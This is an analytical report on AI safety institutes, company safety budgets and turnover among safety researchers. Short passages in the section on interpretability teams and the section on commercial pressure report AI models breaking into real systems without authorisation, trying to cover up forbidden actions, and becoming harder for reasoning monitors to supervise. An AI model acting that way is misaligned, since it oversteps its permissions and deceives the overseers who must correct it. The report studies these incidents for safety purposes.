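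The centre has continued to publish some research since the reported order, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes three assessments of Chinese models from that period, as well as guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. On 24 November the centre released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, with comments open until February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

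The pause seems to have affected mainly reports on American models. The list includes no full assessment of an American model since the joint tests with the UK in 2024, so publication of these reports had largely stopped before June. Reports on Chinese models still include American results for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, includes scores for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of writing software exploits, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%.

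CAISI got the American scores by testing versions of the models with some of their safeguards switched off. The companies don't give such versions to most university researchers, so when CAISI keeps a result of this kind private, outside researchers can't simply repeat the test. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download and examine GLM-5.2.

Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models no longer include findings on propaganda and censorship. Khanna complained about the omission, since CAISI was supposed to study both under the administration's own AI plan. The 21-page GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards, but has no section on censorship. It is unclear whether CAISI stopped doing these tests or only stopped publishing the results.

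In May 2026 the Commerce Department also took down a web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* links the removal to a struggle over AI policy among Commerce, the intelligence agencies and officials who favoured the industry.

UK AISI's findings have continued to reach the public, partly through the companies it works with. Anthropic's safety documents for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, and so does OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6. None of the three credits CAISI with finding any, though CAISI may have reported problems privately. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also let CAISI publish alongside a partner that seems to have faced no similar order.

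In that assessment, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Researchers and companies could use these results in the four days before the model's planned release for download.

### Moves towards the White House and Downing Street

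In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still at the centre, and the story does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Critics worry, with good reason, that political staff could change or hold back findings that might embarrass AI companies. That year, the White House reportedly removed one director because of a former employer, and one of its officials helped to stop the centre's reports. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to find out who gave an instruction.

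Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because distance from the White House had left CAISI with little influence. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. Senior White House staff, the treasury secretary and business leaders had far more influence.

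A centre that reports to the White House might at least be consulted earlier. So far there is no sign of extra money, since the administration made its $28 million request months before the move. Greater influence would also help outside researchers less if the centre could not publish the findings behind its advice.

The UK government also moved UK AISI closer to the head of government that year, but did so openly. Andy Burnham's new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. The minister Ruth Anderson told the House of Lords that UK AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

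Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes about 12 months, or three generations of the most advanced models. Staff may need new contracts, computer systems and managers while the models they test keep improving. Anderson replied that AI would now have a dedicated minister attending Cabinet. She also confirmed the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, but Computer Weekly reports no similar promise for UK AISI.

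Parliament at least knows which minister to question. In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and set a two-week deadline for answers (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). UK AISI's closeness to the prime minister could still become a problem if a future prime minister disliked its findings. Nobody seems to have reported interference so far, though the move is too recent to judge.

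### The bill to put CAISI into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI on its own authority, so a commerce secretary could rename, reorganise or close it without a vote in Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would write the centre and its duties into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money, so Congress would still have to fund the centre through its yearly budget. The $20 million is less than the $28 million the administration requested for 2027.

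Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but feared delaying the bill. A House rule stops bills from authorising more for an agency than the ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

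The bill does not seem to have had another vote. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. They could attach it to a larger bill before then, but they have very little time.

The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some members of the committee have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting business can conflict with safety testing. Moving the centre might protect it from that conflict of interest, but would cause another reorganisation.

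Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might reassure prospective staff. It would do less to prevent the problems of 2026. The White House could still remove a director it disliked, and neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions a provision in the bill giving the centre a right to publish.

### The Alan Turing Institute and Canada

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, went through a much more disruptive change of mandate than UK AISI. In July 2025 Kyle asked it to focus on defence and national security, and indicated that its future funding could depend on how it responded. Only the year before, the government had awarded it £100 million over five years.

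The institute, a charity outside government, was already reorganising. It closed or moved out projects on subjects such as online safety, housing and health inequality, and told about 50 people that their jobs were at risk. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September. Most of the affected work was not AI safety research, but the case is a warning about multi-year grants, because a five-year award gave the Turing's researchers little protection once the minister responsible for it wanted different research.

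Canada's institute has had less money and less disruption. In 2024 the government promised C$50 million over five years, about US$7 million a year, and it opened the institute that November. Four months later Mark Carney became prime minister, and his AI minister wanted less emphasis on regulation and more on economic growth. The institute continued despite this change and joined the Alignment Project in July 2025.

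A fixed budget of this kind lets a small institute make plans that outlast an election, but the amount doesn't rise with the cost of the work. If testing a new model costs twice as much in the fifth year as in the first, the institute can afford only half as many tests.

### Money and politics as causes of interruption

At CAISI and UK AISI, the limits on publication have probably done the most to interrupt useful work. CAISI's staff could keep testing American models, but outside researchers could no longer expect to see results they had no other way of getting. The rapid changes of director come second. Testing continued, but the changes left nobody with the time and standing to argue for releasing the results. The changes of mandate redirected some work at both institutes, but only the Turing's new mandate helped to end whole lines of research.

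CAISI's budget has kept it small but has not caused any of these interruptions. Congress had also provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, so its regular funding was steady when the White House removed Burns and ordered the pause. The administration was asking for more money for the centre at the time. With a budget like UK AISI's, CAISI could have hired more testers and perhaps found more of the weaknesses that companies list in their safety documents, but it would still have needed permission to publish.

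The job losses at NIST had more to do with politics than with money. The 700 posts had gone before the 2026 budget became law, and that budget cut the laboratories' funding by less than 2%. Most of the departures came during the administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce. Congress could fund replacements, but training them to the same level would take years.

The effects of funding and political support are harder to separate in the UK. UK AISI's larger budget helps it hire good people, and their findings give ministers a reason to keep funding it. But it has had consistent political support, so its record can't show how well a well-funded institute would survive a hostile government. At the Alan Turing Institute, the government used the threat of losing funding to change the research.

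## Safety budgets inside AI companies

Executives at an AI company can change its safety team's research in an ordinary planning meeting, whereas a minister who wants to change a safety institute's research has to write letters, threaten its budget or replace its director. The same executives decide how much computing power goes to customers and to building the next model, so the safety team has to compete for it with the parts of the business that bring in money.

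### What a safety team has to ask for

Salaries are the easiest part of a safety budget to fund, because one more researcher costs very little compared with what an AI company spends on chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

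Computing power is harder to get. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's leaders set compute budgets every quarter. Researchers who needed more before the next budget meeting could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity outside the budget. A year-long project therefore needed its compute renewed at several meetings, and anyone who needed extra compute to test an idea mid-quarter needed an executive's approval.

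Safety researchers also need access to models before release, and sometimes to a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Employees usually get this access far more easily than outsiders, but a company that tightens security around its models may let fewer of its own staff study them.

Safety researchers also need permission to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. An unpublished finding can still make one company's models safer, but nobody outside the company can check it or use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic develops, which relies on those methods being published.

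### Why compute can run short when money does not

A company can hire another researcher by spending more, but it has to order chips and data centres long in advance. Until they arrive, any chip the safety team uses is unavailable to customers and to capability researchers, who work on making models more powerful. Anthropic has plenty of cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the company's filing for investors lists $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, and expects it to need more.

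If a chip costs $2.50 an hour, running 1,000 of them for a year would cost about $22 million, as much as employing 22 researchers at $1 million each. A team can do theory and small experiments with far fewer chips, but testing a new training method on one of the largest models may take thousands.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models where extra chips for safety research could come from. In the model, an AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs the danger at each capability level already reached and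 makes customers wait longer for better AI models.

Under Gan's main assumptions, moving compute early on from serving customers to safety research cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well would improve either result by no more than about one percentage point. These figures depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

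Gan's results on timing are more useful for judging companies' promises. In the main version of the model, safety research should get its compute early. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also makes AI models more capable.

### OpenAI's Superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

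One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, and described several possible interpretations. The table shows four of them as percentages of the computing that the chips OpenAI had in July 2023 could do in one year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
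| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The first reading gives the team four times as much in total as the other readings, and twenty times as much in the first year as the last reading does. The team lasted about ten months, so OpenAI could have given it 1% in that time and still argued that it was on schedule.

The words "secured to date" also tied the promise to the chips OpenAI had in July 2023. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute roughly triples each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, the team's share would fall from 20% to about 7% after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three, even under the most generous reading of the promise.

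Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all said it never received anything close to 20%. Its share of the regular quarterly budget was far smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published an experiment in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

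The shortage reportedly worsened after November 2023. Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted that month to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned within days, while Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. The sources told Kahn that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. One of them, however, said the problems had existed from the start.

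Sutskever and Leike announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," Leike wrote, adding that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told their team's remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

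OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20%. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They set out an approach with more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories about how to make future, more powerful models safe.

There is strong evidence that the team ran short of compute. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike made the same complaint under his own name. It is less clear why managers refused the requests. They may have cared little about the team's research, or other teams may have been refused just as often.

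Whether OpenAI broke its promise of compute depends on what it meant by it. But it closed the team with more than three of the four years left, so even if it had planned to provide most of the compute in the final year, there was no longer a team to receive it.

### Other teams that companies have broken up

OpenAI broke up another team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the moves to TechCrunch and described them as the kind of routine reorganisation that happens in a fast-moving company.

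The explanation is more believable for this team than it would have been for Superalignment. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Much of the job was explaining that mission to employees and the public, which people can do from other departments. Despite the team's name, closing it probably reduced research far less than closing Superalignment did.

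In 2023, Microsoft and Meta broke up teams that worked on the social effects of AI. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team that March while keeping a separate office for responsible AI. In November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI, where the company was building its new products. Neither team worked mainly on the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

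There is less public evidence about xAI. In February 2026 an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there. This is one person's opinion, and it doesn't show how many people or chips the company had previously assigned to safety.

### Interpretability teams turn to nearer problems

A company can also keep a safety team but change what it studies. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and showing how the parts work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

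Current models are becoming harder to supervise. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor than its earlier models. Methods that inspect a model's internal activity may reveal what its written reasoning leaves out.

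The team also has more incidents to explain. Claude models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. The original aim has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

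Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems chosen because they bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team now tests its progress with experiments.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Neel Nanda, who works on that team, argues that interpretability researchers should judge their work by how well it performs on concrete tasks connected to safety goals. He drew partly on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. Researchers had tried to influence this by directly changing the model's internal activity, and a simple method worked better than more complex ones.

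These reasons are mostly scientific, and the teams may well be right. Still, both teams now favour work their employers can use soon, and both have dropped some of the work least likely to benefit a company. Outside groups could continue the long-term research using models that anyone can download, but they would have far less computing power and usually no access to the newest models.

If AI changes the world within a few years, as Coefficient's leaders think it may, eighteen months may not be a short horizon, and a ten-year project could finish too late to help. If progress is slower, the field may turn out to have had too few people working on the harder questions.

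### Anthropic's delayed model

In November 2026 Anthropic made a larger sacrifice for safety when it delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

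Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The move could matter more than the delay if the researchers stay after January.

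The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing a month earlier that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay was short, but it was more than he had expected from a company preparing to sell shares.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, since Anthropic can fall behind a rival on one model while its smaller-scale research continues almost as before. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take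 many years of slower development.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. That is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders would need to see how Anthropic used its chips before and during the delay to know how much computing power went to safety.

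### Measuring a company's safety effort

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12%. The estimate gave outsiders a first look at how the company divides its computing power.

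If half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter went to research and development, and the July week was typical, safety research's six percent share was worth about $300 million. At that rate, the annual total would be $1.2 billion, equal to about two-thirds of all the private giving to AI safety expected in 2026. The half is only a guess. If research and development received a quarter of the spending instead, the annual total would be $600 million.

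The figure covers only one week, and it depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, for example, protects the public but also makes the product easier to sell. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would help establish how it defines safety work. Comparing companies would still require a shared definition.

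The table compares the few available measures. The staff figures are rough 2025 estimates from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the grades come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025.

| Company | Technical safety staff | Safety share of research compute | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | about 6% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 15 | – | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | – | C |
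| xAI | – | – | D |
| Meta | – | – | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same grade even though one has more than twice the estimated safety staff of the other. The grades may still be right, because the institute assesses a company's policies and openness as well as its research, and a small team can work under good rules. The staff estimates are also doubtful. Forty people would be less than 1% of Anthropic's present workforce of about 5,300, but the company has grown a great deal since 2025, and many employees do some safety work without belonging to a safety team.

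SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' plans for managing risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the company loosened its safety policy. This put Anthropic in the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A rating like this can change as soon as a company rewrites a document, even if its researchers' work stays the same.

Published papers are easier to count. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. But a team that spends a year building monitors for its company's products may publish little, and a company can reduce its paper count simply by tightening its publication rules.

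Goals with deadlines are another way to check a company's work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October.

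This goal had a test and a deadline, which OpenAI's 20% promise lacked. But Anthropic judged the result itself and can revise its goals. Around the time it set this goal, it dropped an earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

### Commercial pressure and demand for safety

Industry insiders quoted in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) say the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The case of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports their view. OpenAI had presented the team's work as critical to civilisation, but the team could not get enough chips after it lost its most powerful supporter. Research on controlling future systems competes for chips with products that bring in revenue immediately, and it may never bring in any itself.

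A stock market listing adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the filing, Anthropic also presents using AI to speed up AI research as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

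Anthropic's legal structure offers some protection. The company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). But Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The duty to balance interests also does not specify how many chips an alignment team should get.

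Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards safety. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and offers no figures, but he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

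Incidents create more visible demand for safety work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during testing, and the following month UK AISI reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company changed its practices within weeks, and few researchers could have won resources that quickly by warning about a danger nobody had yet seen.

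Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different kinds of research. Customers and incidents create demand for monitors, misuse filters and tests of the next model, but much less for research on systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI's leaders put more emphasis on current models in 2024, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to more practical problems in 2025, as did Anthropic's in 2026. Commercial pressure seems more likely to shift safety research at these companies towards problems their products already have than to eliminate it.

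When a company spreads its safety staff across teams, a safety researcher on the team that trains a model can change the training while it is under way and use that team's chips without asking for a separate budget. This arrangement suits testing and monitoring, and it may make safety harder to ignore than a separate department would.

Placing safety researchers in product teams suits long-term research less well. A researcher whose manager has a product to launch will struggle to justify spending a year on a problem unrelated to the launch. A separate team can give researchers that time, but only if it controls enough compute for their work. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not, even though one of its leaders had co-founded the company.

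## How often safety staff leave, why, and where they go

Few departures are as visible as those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI, and a team can lose most of its members without anyone outside noticing. Turnover is the share of an organisation's staff who leave in a given period, and retention is the share who stay. If a share d of the staff leaves each year, the share of the original team remaining after t years is:

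share remaining = (1 − d)^t

| Yearly turnover | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 8% |

If 20% of a team leaves each year, about half the original members remain after three years. This estimate assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave at any time. In practice people often leave together, so a team may lose nobody for two years and then half its members in a month.

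Turnover data normally record only changes of employer, not whether people also gave up their research topic or left the field. Leike moved to Anthropic in 2024 and continued to work on alignment. Some of the Superalignment staff who stayed at OpenAI joined teams where they could work on similar projects, but others may have had to change topic without appearing in a turnover figure. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, wrote on leaving that he hoped to study poetry, which would take him out of the field.

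### Retention at AI companies

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published the most widely quoted retention figures, which show how many of each company's recruits were still there after two years. The table converts these into yearly turnover. The figure for the whole technology industry comes from Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*, which gives no clear source for it.

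| Employer | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |
| Technology industry | 40–50% | 29–37% |

On these figures, the AI companies keep their staff better than most technology firms. But the recruits counted joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic was tiny then, and people who join a tiny company with a strong mission may be unusually loyal. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes a similar point about a later SignalFire report, which ranked Meta first among big technology firms because it hired two engineers for each one who left.

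The newest data come from Zeki, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 22 people joined Anthropic in 2025 for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7:1 at OpenAI and 3:1 at Meta. At Google DeepMind, it fell from about 12:1 in spring 2023 to roughly 2:1 in the third quarter of 2026.

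A ratio like this depends on hiring as much as on departures. If two companies each lost 20 of their 100 staff, but one hired 440 people and the other hired 40, their ratios would be 22 to 1 and 2 to 1. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. A company's percentage growth over a year, divided by the ratio minus one, gives the number of people who left per 100 staff at the start of that year. If Anthropic and OpenAI grew in 2025 at their average rates (152% and 97% a year), Anthropic lost about 7 people per 100 and OpenAI about 21. The gap is therefore real, but much smaller than it appears from the ratios.

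Neither SignalFire nor Zeki separates safety researchers from other staff. Zeki also excludes managers, so the departure of a head of safety would not normally count. These data would not show whether a safety team had much higher or lower turnover than its company.

One way round this problem is to count how many of a paper's authors have since left. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the 2021 AlphaFold2 paper on protein structure have left Google DeepMind. That is about 11% a year, close to SignalFire's figure for the whole company. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the company had also reassigned most of the original authors within the previous year, so counting departures alone greatly understates how fast the team broke up. Anyone could do the same count for well-known safety papers, but nobody seems to have published one.

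### Safety institutes, nonprofits and universities

There is no official turnover figure for UK AISI alone. About 100 people joined its former parent department and 30 left in 2023/24, counting only staff on its payroll, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. A second answer with the same title gives a total of 148 leavers since the department's records began. Neither answer includes the headcount needed to calculate turnover, and most of the department's employees did not test AI models.

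UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so losing a few people barely changes its overall turnover, even if they are its research leaders. AISI's *Careers* page quotes Geoffrey Irving ("Former Chief Scientist") and Yarin Gal ("Former Research Director") praising the institute as a place to work. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions frustration with rigid promotion structures in the British public sector, and adds that slow security clearance can keep experts new to the country out of classified discussions.

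US government staff can be dismissed before they choose to leave, and an institute that has just hired most of its staff is unusually exposed to orders to fire probationary employees. In early 2025, nearly all employees of the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, were on probation, which made them easy to dismiss, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A government memo on probationary staff seemed to threaten the whole institute until the administration clarified that it was not ordering agencies to fire them.

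The available evidence on nonprofits is mostly about whether people stay in the field. MATS says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but it selects people who already want such careers, and some of the others may still be studying. The figure also doesn't show how often alumni change employers. A turnover rate is not very informative for a nonprofit with ten staff, since one resignation changes it by ten percentage points.

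University research groups have high turnover by design. A hypothetical professor with three postdocs on three-year contracts and six students on six-year doctorates would lose one postdoc and one student in a typical year, or 20% of a group of ten. These groups differ from companies in that the professor usually stays and knows years ahead when the others will leave.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

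The best-documented cluster of safety departures was at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the company and that about 16 were left by August (Goldman, 2024). Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman's article, *Exodus at OpenAI*, names eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns.

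SignalFire's data imply that OpenAI as a whole loses 18% of its staff a year. At that rate, about four of the 30 safety staff would have left in eight months. Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 did, so his count would have to be badly wrong for this to be ordinary turnover.

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave these numbers, although he still had friends doing this work there. The total also depends on who counts as an AGI safety researcher, since OpenAI employed other people to make its current models safe. The company did not offer its own count, and told Goldman it was proud of its record. The 2025 headcount of the field put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15, close to Kokotajlo's 16, but its author may have relied on his estimate.

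"It's not been like a coordinated thing," Kokotajlo said. He thought people were giving up one by one as OpenAI turned towards products.

The departures continued that autumn. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left in October, and OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and split the rest among other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. A policy researcher from the same group left soon afterwards, believing she could now do more for safe AGI from outside. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November.

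Most of those whose next jobs are publicly known stayed in AI. Leike, Schulman and Burns all went to Anthropic, though Schulman left within months for Thinking Machines, a startup that Weng also joined. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September. The field probably lost far fewer people than OpenAI did, but some who left OpenAI may now spend less time on safety.

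### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024. He announced his departure in January 2025 and said the pace of AI development frightened him. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, left at the end of 2025 and joined Leike's team at Anthropic. The table lists some of the main public departures of 2026.

| Month | Who | Job | Was it a safety job? |
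|---|---|---|---|
| February | Mrinank Sharma | Led Safeguards Research at Anthropic | Yes |
| February | Zoë Hitzig | Researcher at OpenAI | Partly |
| March | Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics and hardware at OpenAI | No |
| May (announced) | Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist at UK AISI | Yes |
| July | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist at OpenAI, formerly head of mission alignment | Partly |
| July | Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams at OpenAI | Yes |
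| July | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems at OpenAI | Yes |
| August | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics at OpenAI | Partly |
| September | Jacob Coxon | Trained models at Anthropic | No |

OpenAI again lost the most senior people. Gizmodo noted that Achiam resigned four days before news broke of Heidecke's departure, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal and Bakalar, who had been there less than a year, also left. Heidecke had succeeded Weng in 2024, so his interim replacement, Saachi Jain, is the third person to run safety systems in about two years. The safety teams now report to a vice president of research and safety. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

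It can be hard to tell even whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true if the company kept the team's name and some of its staff but moved others.

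### The reasons people give

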